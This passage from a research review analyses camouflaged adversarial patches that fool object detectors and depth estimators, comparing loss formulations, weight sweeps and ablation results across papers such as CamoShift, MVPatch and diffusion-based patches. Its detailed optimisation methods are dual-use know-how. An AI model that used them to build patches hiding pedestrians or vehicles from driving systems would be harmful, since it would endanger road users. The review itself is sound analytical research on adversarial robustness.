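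A printed patch cannot move a car in an infrared image. Zhu and colleagues say the shift models the mismatch in moving scenes when two sensors have different exposure times or frame rates. But here the optimiser sets the mismatch, while an attacker on a road would have to accept whatever the sensors produced. CamoShift's full results therefore measure the combined effect of a camouflaged patch and a favourable sensor error.

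### Choosing the region as well as the pattern

Cheng and colleagues attack distance estimation by trying to make a vehicle seem farther away than it is. Their attack loss is the average of (1/d)² over the vehicle's pixels, where d is the estimated distance. A pixel contributes 0.020 at 7 metres, 0.005 at 14 metres and 0.001 at 28 metres. Increasing d therefore lowers the loss most for pixels that still look close, and has less effect as d grows.

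Cheng and colleagues compute their loss over the whole vehicle, although the patch covers only part of it. An earlier attack had measured success only within the patch, and the errors it caused stayed mostly there. During optimisation, Cheng and colleagues paste the patched vehicle into random street scenes, changing its size, angle and brightness. To match perspective, they place the vehicle higher in the image when it is smaller.

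For Cheng and colleagues, stealth depends on size as well as appearance, and their optimiser searches for a small region where a patch is especially effective. An ordinary mask makes this difficult because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the border. Shifting the border very slightly changes no pixel at all, so there is no gradient to show which way to move it. They replace the jump with a gradual slope built from the function tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For a row i, with top border t and bottom border b, the vertical part of the mask is

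m(i) = ½ · (1 − tanh(i − t) · tanh(i − b))

With t = 10 and b = 20, the value is 0.12 in row 9, 0.5 in row 10, 0.88 in row 11 and almost 1 in row 15. A similar expression handles the left and right borders, and the full mask is the product of the two. Moving a border now changes the mask values near it, so the optimiser can calculate whether the change helps.

The complete objective is

total loss = attack loss + size loss + λ × camouflage loss

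The size loss is the patch's width plus its height, divided by the same sum for the whole image. Cheng and colleagues did not use the area because its gradient would favour moving some borders over others and so bias the shape. The mask starts by covering the whole image. At each step, the L-BFGS algorithm updates the pattern and the Adam algorithm moves only the border with the largest gradient, until the patch has shrunk to a preset share of the vehicle, such as a ninth of its rear.

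Cheng and colleagues found that optimising the patch region strengthened the attack only when the loss covered the whole vehicle. With that loss, the mean distance error rose from 14.95 metres in the best fixed region to 16.84 in the optimised one. When the loss covered only the patch, optimising the region reduced the error from 8.47 metres to 6.38. They explain that a patch-only loss contains no information about the rest of the vehicle, so it cannot guide the region's borders to the most sensitive place.

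In *Rust-Style Patch*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) choose where the patch goes before generating its appearance. They use attention techniques to locate the regions most open to attack, apply a preset size limit, and then use style transfer to generate rust-like patches in those regions. They tested the method on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and on aerial images. Attack success barely improved once the patch exceeded a size ratio of 13.5%, which suggests that a larger patch would only be easier to notice.

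### Why λ values are not comparable

In Cheng and colleagues' objective, λ multiplies the camouflage term, so raising it makes the patch look more natural but weakens the attack. In AdvCam, λ multiplies the attack term instead. Cheng and colleagues used λ = 1 by default and tried values from 0.1 to 100, while AdvCam's values run from 1,000 to 10,000.

Dividing an objective by a constant does not change which patch minimises it, so a style weight of λ is equivalent to an attack weight of 1/λ. Ignoring the size loss, Cheng and colleagues' style weights correspond to attack weights from 10 down to 0.01. At face value, even AdvCam's lowest attack weight is 100 times their highest.

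Values of λ from different papers can't be compared directly, because the losses have different units. AdvCam's attack loss is a difference of logarithms, while Cheng and colleagues' is an inverse squared distance, which is only 0.02 for a car at 7 metres. The style losses also differ. Gatys and colleagues divide the squared difference between Gram matrices by 4n²m², for n features and m positions, whereas Cai and colleagues divide it by nm. In a layer with 64 features and 224 × 224 positions, the second formula gives a loss about 12.8 million times larger for the same two Gram matrices. A λ of 1 in one paper could therefore correspond to a λ of several million in another.

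Even within one paper, the effect of a given λ can change with the feature network, number of layers or image size. λ measures neither attack strength nor naturalness, so to compare two attacks, a reader needs their measured strength at a similar level of naturalness.

### How the two goals conflict

Each loss has a gradient, which shows how a small change to any pixel would raise or lower that loss. The optimiser adjusts the pixels against the gradient to reduce the loss. When two losses call for opposite changes to the same pixel, their weights determine which way it changes.

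In an invented example, a patch has two pixels. The attack loss falls fastest when their brightness changes in the direction (3, 1), which brightens both pixels, the first three times as much. The camouflage loss falls fastest in the direction (−2, 1), which darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. The two directions conflict only at the first pixel. If the attack loss has weight λ, the combined step is λ × (3, 1) + (−2, 1). Multiplying this step by each loss's direction, pixel by pixel, and adding the products gives how much that loss falls, up to a common factor for the step's length.

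| Attack weight λ | Combined step | Improvement in attack | Improvement in camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 1.75) | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 3) | 15 | −5 |

Between 0.5 and 1, a single step improves both losses. Above 1, the attack gets stronger but the patch looks less natural, and below 0.5 the reverse happens.

The range of weights that improve both losses changes as the patch is optimised. Early on, many pixels can often be changed in ways that reduce both. Eventually the optimiser uses up these changes, and the directions that reduce each loss fastest become exact opposites. From then on, no weight improves one loss without worsening the other, and λ only determines which compromise the optimiser settles on. A patch that has not reached this point can still improve on both losses, so a paper that reports a better balance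 than its rivals may have found a better objective or may just have optimised for longer.

### Fixed weights, searches and hard limits

The simplest approach is to fix the weights in advance. Cai and colleagues, who cover a whole vehicle with a desert or jungle texture, add four losses without any weights between them:

total loss = smoothness + attack + style + printability

The printability loss sums each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. The optimiser starts with a texture of random noise, renders it on a three-dimensional car model and backpropagates the gradient through the renderer to the texture. Without explicit weights, the balance between the four losses depends on their units and normalisation, and it shifts during optimisation as some losses fall faster than others. Cheng and colleagues' content loss, for example, starts at zero, so it does not affect the first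 step, however large its weight.

AdvCam's search over λ adapts the balance to each picture. A picture that is easy to attack keeps more of its natural look, and a difficult one gets a heavier attack weight. Because the search stops at the first success, it approximates the original definition of an adversarial example, the smallest change that alters the model's answer, with camouflage loss in place of the size of the change. Stopping there also leaves little margin for anything the simulated transformations omit. The search checks whether the attack works but not whether the result still looks natural. Its only safeguard for appearance is the upper limit of 10,000 on λ, which Duan and colleagues chose by experiment. The search may also need to try up to ten settings for one picture.

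A hard limit on appearance avoids the need for a camouflage weight. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *SAAM*, start from a natural image N, such as a painting that might hang on a wall, and add a perturbation δ. Their patch is N + δ, and they minimise

total loss = 1 × depth loss + 0.5 × smoothness loss

After every update, a projection step brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its value in N back within that distance. The method uses no Gram matrix or content loss. Within the limit, only the smoothness loss restrains the attack, and the optimiser gains nothing by exceeding the limit.

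The appearance of a SAAM patch therefore depends heavily on ε, for which the paper gives two values, 0.3 in the text and 0.03 in its list of settings. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger value allows changes of about 77 steps out of 255 and the smaller one about 8. The first could visibly alter a painting, while the second would be hard to see. (The paper also uses λ for the learning rate, which has nothing to do with either camouflage or attack.)

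A pixel limit also restricts the patch more than a style loss does. Moving a rust flake a few centimetres would look equally natural and leave the style loss almost unchanged, but it could change many pixels by far more than ε. Guesmi and colleagues use a pixel limit, which suits a painting or poster, where the parts have to stay in place. For rust or mud, the limit rules out many patterns that people would accept as natural.

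### CamoShift's adaptive weights

Zhu and colleagues argue that fixed weights are often unstable because the best balance changes during training. Their alternative, the harmonic adversarial loss, recalculates the weights at every step:

total loss = (1 + β_att) × attack + λ_h × (1 + β_cost) × cost

β_att = exp(−cost / T_cost), β_cost = exp(−attack / T_att)

The temperatures T_cost and T_att set how quickly the weights respond, and λ_h is a fixed weight on the cost. Each β depends on the other term's loss. When the patch looks unnatural, the cost is high and β_att approaches zero, so the attack counts for less. Likewise, the attack loss is high while the detector is still confident, so β_cost approaches zero and the camouflage counts for less.

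In an invented example, both temperatures are 1, the attack loss is 0.8 and the cost is 0.1. The factor on the attack is then 1.90 and the factor on the cost is 1.45. If the two losses swap values, the factors swap too, and the weight of the attack relative to the cost falls from 1.31 to 0.76 times the fixed balance set by λ_h.

As long as neither loss is negative, each β lies between 0 and 1, so each factor (1 + β) lies between 1 and 2 and their ratio stays between ½ and 2. The adaptive weights can therefore at most double or halve the balance that λ_h sets, which is not enough to correct a λ_h that is wrong by a factor of 100. AdvCam's search, by comparison, covers a tenfold range.

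The formulas also need a stop-gradient, which makes the optimiser treat the β values as constants when it calculates how to change the patch. Without it, the optimiser could lower the total by making the patch uglier, because a higher cost shrinks the weight on the attack. For example, with λ_h and both temperatures set to 1, an attack loss of 2 and a cost of 0.1 give a total of 3.92. If the cost rises to 0.2 and the attack loss stays at 2, the total falls to 3.86.

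It also makes the method simpler than it appears. The direction of a step depends only on the ratio between the two weights, and a little algebra shows that the same directions result from minimising a fixed objective:

(T_att / λ_h) · ln(1 + exp(attack / T_att)) + T_cost · ln(1 + exp(cost / T_cost))

Apart from the constant 1/λ_h, each term is a slightly curved function of the original loss, with a slope that rises from ½ when the loss is zero towards 1 when it is large. The adaptive weights therefore make a loss count up to twice as much when it is high as when it is near zero, and only the lengths of the steps differ.

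In Zhu and colleagues' tests, adding the harmonic loss improved both attack success and similarity to the original surface. Because the range of adjustment is so narrow, a well-chosen fixed weight might have achieved much of the same gain. It would also have been easier to reproduce, since the full CamoShift objective has fifteen weights and two temperatures.

The limit of 2 may have one exception. CamoShift measures disagreement between the visible and infrared features with cosine similarity, which can in principle fall to −1. If that made the whole attack loss negative, β_cost would exceed 1 and the camouflage would receive more than double its normal weight.

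## How much attack strength does a natural look cost, and why?

Researchers can measure how much camouflage weakens an attack by changing only the camouflage and testing every version on the same images and model. Three experiments come close to this. In each, moderate camouflage removed between a sixth and a third of the measured effect. In one, pushing the patch towards an exact copy of a harmless image removed nearly all of the effect.

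### Attack weight and region size in AdvCam

In an older experiment, Duan and colleagues measured AdvCam's attack success but not how natural the results looked. They ran it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 categories, with attack weights from 1,000 to 10,000 and square regions from 40 to 120 pixels wide. Raising the attack weight with the region fixed increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the region with the weight fixed increased it by up to 40%.

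Area had a stronger effect than weight in this experiment over similar ranges (ninefold for area, tenfold for weight). An attacker who needs more strength can therefore keep the natural texture and cover more of the object with it. A larger patch is easier to notice, but a style loss does not measure this because it compares textures regardless of how much surface they cover.

Duan and colleagues did not measure naturalness at each weight, so their results don't show how much worse the patches looked as they grew stronger. They also chose the styles and locations at random, which they say may have weakened both the camouflage and the attack.

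### MVPatch and the harmless-picture control

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *MVPatch*, measured both the naturalness and the attack strength of a patch that hides people from detectors while resembling a chosen picture. Their camouflage term uses the squared pixel-by-pixel difference between the patch and the picture instead of Gram matrices, after applying the same random rotations, flips and crops to both. The naturalness weight multiplies this term. The attack term is the average object confidence of five YOLO-family detectors.

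They raised the naturalness weight from 1 to 3 and averaged mAP over eight detectors, including three that the optimisation had not used. Their naturalness score combines two measures of similarity to the picture. Plain grey and random noise score 0, and the picture itself scores 100. The last column of the table shows how far each patch lowered mAP from the 65.70% that the detectors reached when people carried the unaltered picture.

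| Patch | Naturalness score | Detector mAP | Drop from harmless picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 75.09% | – |
| Plain grey | 0 | 74.05% | – |
| Harmless picture | 100 | 65.70% | 0 |
| Weight 1 | 35.59 | 32.30% | 33.4 |
| Weight 1.25 | 42.11 | 32.19% | 33.5 |
| Weight 1.5 | 56.77 | 34.39% | 31.3 |
| Weight 1.75 | 62.48 | 33.13% | 32.6 |
| Weight 2 | 68.14 | 33.98% | 31.7 |
| Weight 2.25 | 72.97 | 37.49% | 28.2 |
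| Weight 2.5 | 76.08 | 36.63% | 29.1 |
| Weight 2.75 | 78.94 | 37.46% | 28.2 |
| Weight 3 | 81.01 | 39.69% | 26.0 |

The harmless picture is a necessary control because any picture held in front of a person covers part of the body and may confuse the detector. This one lowered mAP by 8.4 points compared with plain grey, although nobody had optimised it to do so. The weight-3 patch lowered mAP by 34.4 points compared with grey, but about a quarter of that drop comes from the picture itself.

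The size of this effect depends on the detector. The harmless picture cut the mAP of YOLOv3-tiny, a small and fast detector, from 80.69% to 57.04%, but cut Faster R-CNN's only from 61.75% to 60.66%. The choice of blank control also matters. When Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested another attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, average mAP was 56.27% with a random-noise patch and 50.48% with a white one.

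Raising the weight from 1 to 3 reduced MVPatch's attack strength, measured against the harmless picture, from 33.4 to 26 points, a 22% drop. Only 1.7 points of that drop came between weights 1 and 2, while the naturalness score nearly doubled, and the other 5.7 came between weights 2 and 3. Zhou and colleagues chose 2.5 because 20 participants generally perceived patches with a naturalness score above 75 as more natural, though the score measures similarity to a picture, which is only a proxy for what people judge.

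The sweep starts at a naturalness weight of 1, where the patch has already lost some attack strength. Zhou and colleagues also made a patch with no camouflage (a weight of zero), and mAP with that patch averages 25.4% across the same eight detectors. Going from zero to 1 therefore raised mAP by about 7 points, roughly as much as going from 1 to 3.

The paper also reports inconsistent results for weight 2.5. The sweep gives an mAP of 36.63%, but the comparisons with other attacks use a patch labeled with the same weight that has an mAP of 32.20%. That patch's cosine similarity to the picture is 97.91%, close to the sweep's 97.87% for weight 1.25 and well below its 99.30% for weight 2.5. The patch in the main comparisons may therefore be stronger and less natural than its label implies.

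### Adding camouflage to CamoShift

Zhu and colleagues built up CamoShift, the attack on combined visible and infrared detectors, one component at a time. They tested each version on aerial images of vehicles against the COMO detector. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported nothing at either the vehicle's original position or its shifted position in the infrared image. SSIM measures how similar the patched area is to the vehicle's original surface.

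| Components | Success rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 0.972 |
| Infrared adapter | 53.1% | 0.892 |
| Adapter and camouflage | 44.2% | 0.937 |
| Adapter, camouflage and infrared shift | 60.2% | 0.923 |
| All of these and the harmonic loss | 64.2% | 0.975 |

Adding camouflage lowered attack success by 8.9 points, a relative drop of 17%, and recovered a little over half of the similarity that the adapter had lost. Zhu and colleagues explain that stronger camouflage constrains the optimisation and makes effective attacks harder to find.

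The final version is both stronger and more similar to the vehicle than the uncamouflaged one. However, 16.0 of the 20.0 points gained after the camouflage step came from the simulated infrared shift, which does not improve the texture and which a printed patch can't produce. The harmonic loss, which rebalances attack and camouflage during optimisation, added the other 4.0 points and also raised SSIM. Zhu and colleagues did not report a version with the shift but without camouflage, so we don't know how much camouflage weakens the full attack.

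### Style weight and patch size in an attack on depth estimation

Cheng and colleagues, whose patch makes a car look farther away than it is, varied their style weight by a factor of 1,000 while keeping the patch region and the car's position in the test scenes fixed. In the table, the affected area is the share of the car's pixels with a distance error of at least 10 metres, and SSIM measures how similar the patch is to the style image.

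| Style weight | Mean distance error | Affected area | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.09 m | 37.3% | 0.108 |
| 1 | 7.69 m | 24.6% | 0.575 |
| 10 | 1.44 m | 0.3% | 0.924 |
| 100 | 0.65 m | 0.1% | 0.993 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced the error by 31%. Raising it another tenfold left only 13% of the original error and almost no pixels that were off by 10 metres. Cheng and colleagues call their default weight of 1 a good balance. However, the attack nearly disappears somewhere between 1 and 10, and they tested no weights in that range, so a weight there could make the patch look much better while weakening the attack only a little more.

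The last row can serve as a rough harmless control, which the ablation lacks. With an SSIM of 0.993, that patch is almost identical to the style image, so the 0.65 metres it causes are probably close to what an ordinary sticker with that design would cause. Subtracting this baseline makes the drop in attack strength slightly steeper, from 10.4 metres at weight 0.1 to 0.8 metres at weight 10.

In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues varied the patch size from one ninth to one third of the car's rear. Larger patches increased both the distance error and the affected area for all three depth networks. They also fed the distorted distances to a 3D object detector and counted how often it missed the car. The smallest patch succeeded in 93% to 98% of scenes, depending on the network, and the largest succeeded in every scene. Tripling the area raised this success rate only slightly because it was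 already close to 100%.

The patch's position had a larger effect than a moderate change in style weight. Across nine fixed regions of equal area, attacks on one of the networks caused errors ranging from 3.23 to 14.95 metres. An attacker may therefore be able to offset some loss of strength by moving the patch.

### Why a constraint costs strength

All three experiments point in the direction that simple logic predicts. Let S(p) be the strength of a patch p, P the set of all patches that fit the region, and N the subset that looks natural. Then

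max of S(p) over N ≤ max of S(p) over P

because every natural patch is also in P. At the true optimum, a constraint can leave an attack as strong as before or weaken it, but cannot strengthen it. *SwitchPatch* (2025) has a similar theorem for patches with several attack goals. A solution must lie in the overlap of the sets that satisfy each goal, so the set of solutions shrinks as goals are added. Strictly, it cannot grow, since a requirement that every solution already meets excludes nothing.

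The same holds for weights. Suppose a researcher raises the camouflage weight from λ₁ to λ₂. The best patch at the first weight has attack loss A₁ and camouflage loss C₁, and the best patch at the second has A₂ and C₂. Each patch is the best at its own weight, so

A₁ + λ₁C₁ ≤ A₂ + λ₁C₂

A₂ + λ₂C₂ ≤ A₁ + λ₂C₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₂ − C₁) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, C₂ ≤ C₁, and the first line then gives A₂ ≥ A₁. A higher weight therefore never makes the camouflage worse or the attack better, as long as the optimiser finds the best patch each time.

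The MVPatch results do not fully follow this rule. The naturalness score rises at every step, but mAP falls at three of the eight, by up to 1.3 points. The optimiser may have missed the best patch at some weights. The difference in measurements may also contribute, because the attack loss uses average confidence on five detectors during training, while mAP comes from eight detectors and new images. The 1.7-point rise in mAP up to weight 2 is barely larger than this variation, and the later rise is better supported.

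### The Pareto front

One patch dominates another if it is at least as good in both naturalness and strength and better in one of them. *MOS-Attack* (2025), which treats an attack as a problem with several objectives, calls a solution Pareto optimal if no other solution dominates it, and defines the Pareto front as the objective values of all such solutions. If one patch on the front is more natural than another, it is also weaker.

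Three of the nine MVPatch settings are not on the Pareto front because another setting does better on both measures. Weight 1.25 beats 1, 1.75 beats 1.5, and 2.5 beats 2.25. The other six settings form the front for the patches tested, with the harmless picture at its end.

| Point on the front | Naturalness score | Detector mAP | Rise in mAP per extra point of naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1.25 | 42.11 | 32.19% | – |
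| Weight 1.75 | 62.48 | 33.13% | 0.05 |
| Weight 2 | 68.14 | 33.98% | 0.15 |
| Weight 2.5 | 76.08 | 36.63% | 0.33 |
| Weight 2.75 | 78.94 | 37.46% | 0.29 |
| Weight 3 | 81.01 | 39.69% | 1.08 |
| Harmless picture | 100 | 65.70% | 1.37 |

The front is nearly flat at first and then much steeper. It has to end at the harmless picture, because a patch with no pixel differences from that picture is identical to it. The steep final stretch therefore follows partly from how MVPatch defines naturalness. The front also includes only patches that Zhou and colleagues made, and a better optimiser might find patches that dominate all of them.

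Attacks that start from an image generator show a similar conflict. *BadPatch* (2024) reports that further rounds of optimisation strengthened its patches but tended to make them look less natural. In *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) prompted a generator for a picture full of leaf-like green. The patch gradually drifted away from this description during the attack when no terms tied the two together.

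### How much freedom does a texture leave?

The logic above shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size. If some of the strongest patches already look like rust, requiring a rusty look doesn't reduce attack strength. This overlap is more plausible with Gram matching than with pixel matching, because many different images share a Gram matrix. Attack strength therefore need not fall to zero at the low-style-loss end of the front.

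Cheng and colleagues' attack lost almost all its effect at high style weights, which seems to contradict this. But that weight also multiplies the content, smoothness and photorealism losses, so much of the lost strength may be due to those terms. At weight 100, the patch matched the style image almost position by position, which a Gram loss alone does not require.

CamoShift has the same problem because its camouflage component combines a Gram loss with five other terms, four of which compare the patch with the vehicle. Neither experiment varied the Gram loss alone, so neither shows how much it weakens the attack.

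Zhu and colleagues also compared four reference textures and found that the choice hardly affected the success rate. Rust, dried mud, urban camouflage and a floral pattern all gave rates between 65.3% and 66.2%. The reference texture may have had little influence on the finished patches, because their similarity to the vehicle was also almost identical (SSIM between 0.9732 and 0.9738), although rust and flowers look nothing alike. The similar success rates are therefore only weak evidence that every texture leaves enough freedom for a strong attack. The infrared shift probably accounts for much of the patches' success.

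A much tighter constraint does seem to weaken the attack. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds patches from flat-coloured cells in a fixed palette and compares them with unoptimised patches in the same colours. In its first experiment, AP was only slightly lower with the optimised patches than with the unoptimised ones, a much smaller drop than an ordinary adversarial patch would cause. Yet the palette with the least varied colours produced the strongest adversarial effect. The number of patterns a constraint allows is therefore not a reliable guide to attack strength, because it also matters which patterns they are.

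### When a constraint makes an attack stronger

Smoothness terms can appear to be an exception to the trade-off between natural look and attack strength. They make a patch less noisy, which usually makes it look more natural, yet sometimes the attack also gets stronger. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues optimised a patch called AdvAD against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, with and without a smoothness term.

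| Detector | mAP with smoothness term | mAP without it |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 23.61% | 25.04% |
| Faster R-CNN | 29.27% | 37.81% |
| SSD (not used in optimisation) | 32.08% | 31.87% |

Removing the term weakened the attack by 8.5 points on Faster R-CNN and 1.4 on YOLOv5, and barely changed it on SSD. The rule still holds, because it concerns the loss that the optimiser minimises on its training images, and these scores come from a different dataset. A finely speckled patch may exploit details of the training images that do not recur elsewhere. Resizing may also weaken it. The patch is 300 pixels wide during optimisation, and shrinking it to fit a smaller object averages neighbouring pixels, which destroys speckle but preserves broad areas of colour.

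Zhu, Zhou and colleagues say the noisy patches hurt robustness in the physical world. The numbers above come from digital tests, so they support this claim only indirectly. Printing and photographing also blur fine detail, so smoothness could plausibly help physical patches for the same reason. Confirming this would require printing both versions.

*Patch of Invisibility* (2023) similarly reports that a higher smoothness weight improved a black-box attack on a small YOLO detector. Without access to gradients, an optimiser has to search by trial and error. Restricting it to smooth patterns may make a good patch easier to find, even though the best smooth patch can be no stronger than the best patch overall.

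Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, found the same pattern in small digital perturbations of whole images. They added a penalty on the largest pixel change to seven existing attacks on classifiers. LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, improved by 17% on average, and the success rate rose slightly in six of the seven. They averaged success over eight networks but had optimised the attacks on only one of them, so here too the test differed from the training objective. When they varied the penalty's weight in one attack, moderate values kept success stable or raised it slightly, but large values made it collapse.

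Dai and colleagues present evidence that existing attacks were not on the Pareto front and could be made both more successful and less perceptible. Their evidence does not support their broader conclusion that the conflict between these goals is an artefact of comparing attacks at one fixed limit on pixel changes, because for any single attack, including their own, allowing larger changes still raises success and makes the images look worse. They did not test printed images or patches.

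A smoothness term also restricts a patch much less than requiring it to resemble a particular picture. The evidence that constraints can help an attack comes from smoothness terms and limits on pixel changes. When Zhou, Cheng and Zhu strengthened the resemblance to a texture or picture in CamoShift, the attack became weaker overall.

### Why rankings across papers mislead

Comparing a natural-looking patch from one paper with a conspicuous one from another is an unreliable way to estimate how much camouflage weakens an attack, because the choice of detector alone can reverse which patch looks stronger. Zhou and colleagues tested their own uncamouflaged patch and the conspicuous 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, which targets YOLOv2. On YOLOv2, the older patch was far stronger, leaving an mAP of 4.69%, compared with 23.93% for the newer one. Averaged over all eight detectors, the older patch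 was weaker, leaving an mAP of 40.1%, compared with 25.4%.

Which patch is stronger can also depend on the dataset. When Zhu, Zhou and colleagues attacked YOLOv5, AdvAD was slightly stronger than the 2019 patch on COCO (an mAP of 23.61% against 25.24%) but slightly weaker on PASCAL VOC (19.15% against 18.55%).

Their comparison also includes NPAP, a patch designed to look natural. On the COCO photographs, it lowered the mAP of SSD and Faster R-CNN by 11.2 and 7.1 points compared with a grey patch. The 2019 patch lowered them by 19.4 and 13.4 points, so NPAP had a little over half the effect. Neither patch had targeted these two detectors, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But the patches were made with different methods and optimised on different detectors, so the gap can't be attributed to appearance alone.

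Success rates also depend on the confidence threshold. If a patch lowers a detector's confidence score for a person from 0.95 to 0.70, the attack succeeds at the threshold of 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues used in their physical tests, but fails at 0.5. *VFACamou* (2026) reports physical success rates at several thresholds. The definition of success also affects the rate. Against the detector YOLOv8, CamoShift's success rate is 93.7% by the usual definition but 78.4% if the detector must also miss the vehicle at its shifted position.

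Patch area and position vary between papers and are easy to overlook. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, position alone changed the error more than fourfold. Three of their tests attacked the same depth network with the default style weight, yet the mean errors were 16.84, 12.84 and 7.69 metres. That spread is wider than the difference in error between style weights of 0.1 and 1. Running every attack under one protocol removes some of these differences but can introduce others. For example, when Zhu and colleagues retested AdvCam on detectors for their CamoShift paper, they had to add their own infrared adapter to it.

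Dai and colleagues show that testing each attack at only one setting can be misleading, even under a shared protocol. When pixels could change by up to 16 steps out of 255, a basic attack called PGD produced cleaner-looking images than stronger attacks did, but it succeeded only 32% of the time. The stronger attacks reached 32% with smaller changes, and their images then looked better than PGD's. A fair comparison of camouflaged patches would likewise test each method at several camouflage weights and compare naturalness at equal attack strength. Zhou and colleagues tested nine weights and Cheng and colleagues tested four, but the first study measured pedestrian detection and the second measured the distance to a car, so their results aren't directly comparable.

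## Do image generators and whole-surface designs give a better balance?

Adding a style loss to an attack penalises an unnatural look but doesn't rule it out, because a strange-looking patch can still have the lowest total loss if it reduces the attack loss by enough. The alternative is to restrict the search to patterns that already look ordinary. Some researchers do this with image generators, and others with patterns that people expect to see on clothes or vehicles. Many of these designs also cover a whole garment or vehicle, so a strong result may come from a better method or just from a larger patch.

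### Searching a generator's images

In 2021, Hu, Kung and colleagues, in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, made patches with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which tries to tell the generator's images from real photographs. Training the two against each other gradually makes the generator's images more realistic. Hu, Kung and colleagues took BigGAN, a generator already trained on ImageNet photographs, and set it to produce dogs. They left the generator G unchanged and adjusted only its input z, the latent vector, to minimise

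attack loss of G(z) + 0.1 × smoothness loss of G(z)

For each photograph, the attack loss is the highest confidence of any "person" box. The objective has no style or content loss, because the generator is supposed to keep the patch looking natural. The generator also leaves the optimiser only the 120 numbers in the latent vector to adjust, whereas a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values.

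A generator can still produce odd images if its input vector z is unlike those it received in training, which came from a standard normal distribution and so had nearly all their values between −4 and 4. Hu, Kung and colleagues therefore clip every number in z to the range from −τ to τ after each step. They say this limits how far the search moves from its starting point, although their formula limits the distance from zero. Their default τ is 50, which allows values far outside the usual range, so the clipping does not guarantee a natural look. When they made five patches with different largest values in z and asked ten people to rank them, the patches ranked less natural were stronger attacks.

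Diffusion models offer a different way to search for patches. They generate images by starting from noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate a starting patch from a prompt such as "dog". At each optimisation step, they added noise to the patch, removed it in three steps under the same prompt, and pasted the result onto photographs of people. They then passed the detector's gradient back through the denoising steps to update the patch. The denoising pulls the patch back towards images that fit the prompt.

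Lin and colleagues chose about half of the full noise schedule. With less than about 30%, the results resembled those of the GAN method. With more than about 70%, the gradient vanished and the denoising produced attractive images that the attack did not influence.

The table gives mAP on the INRIA photographs of pedestrians, where lower scores mean stronger attacks. Both groups treated each detector's own output on clean images as the correct labels, so every detector would score 100% without a patch. Each GAN or diffusion patch was optimised on the detector in its row. The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues is a single conspicuous patch made for YOLOv2.

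| Detector | Plain grey | 2019 patch | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66% | 2.13% | 12.06% | 11.62% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17% | 22.51% | 34.93% | 28.53% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52% | 8.74% | 10.02% | 8.31% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52% | 12.89% | 22.63% | 14.47% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74% | 3.25% | 8.67% | 8.45% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54% | 39.41% | 42.47% | 37.81% |

Measured against a plain grey baseline, the GAN patches had 76% to 98% of the 2019 patch's effect. This comparison favours the GAN patches, because they were made with access to all six detectors and the 2019 patch was made for only one. The diffusion patches were stronger than the GAN patches, sometimes only slightly, and beat the 2019 patch on two detectors.

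GAN and diffusion patches transferred less well between detectors than the 2019 patch. Lin and colleagues averaged mAP over nine detectors, with lower values indicating a stronger attack. The 2019 patch got 19.86%, compared with 36.99% for a GAN patch and 38.35% for a diffusion patch, both optimised on YOLOv4-tiny. On Faster R-CNN, the GAN patch left an mAP of 59.97%, hardly lower than with a grey square. A better image generator improved the attack on the chosen detector but not the transfer to others.

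### What a generator leaves out

A generator limits the search for a patch in ways that have little to do with how natural the patch looks. BigGAN's dog patch reduced YOLOv4-tiny's mAP to 8.67%, but a peacock patch reduced it only to 25.16%. With a StyleGAN2 generator trained on anime faces, Hu, Kung and colleagues got an mAP between 34% and 40%. All these subjects could plausibly appear on a T-shirt, so the differences depend on which images a generator can make and how well they suit the attack.

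Using expectation over transformation to make the patches more robust barely helped. When Hu, Kung and colleagues tested patches under rotation, shifting, creasing, blurring and partial covering all at once, the detector's mAP was 63.37% for a patch optimised without these changes and 60.44% for one optimised with them. They suspect that the GAN's latent space may be too limited to contain a patch that withstands all of these changes.

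In one test, however, restricting the search to images that fit a text prompt barely weakened the attack. Lin and colleagues optimised patches against YOLOv4-tiny with and without the prompt. Without it, the patch lost its natural look, but the detector's mAP only fell from 8.45% to 8.21%. Many strong patches apparently existed among images that fit the prompt, at least for a detector whose gradients the attacker could use.

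Even a perfect generator could not guarantee that a patch looks natural where it is placed. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) point out that a dog's head looks natural on the front of a T-shirt but weird when repeated all over it. Because the generator does not model the shirt, a design that has to fit its surroundings needs some other constraint.

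### Repainting a whole vehicle with ControlNet

Diff-PGD (2023) combines AdvCam's style matching with a diffusion model. Like AdvCam, it was originally an attack on classifiers and needs a separate optimisation for every picture. Fang and colleagues' vehicle camouflage method, published in March 2026, instead trains an image generator once and reuses it on new pictures. Camouflaging a picture then takes about 7 seconds, compared with 22 for AdvCam and 32 for Diff-PGD, although training takes tens of thousands of steps.

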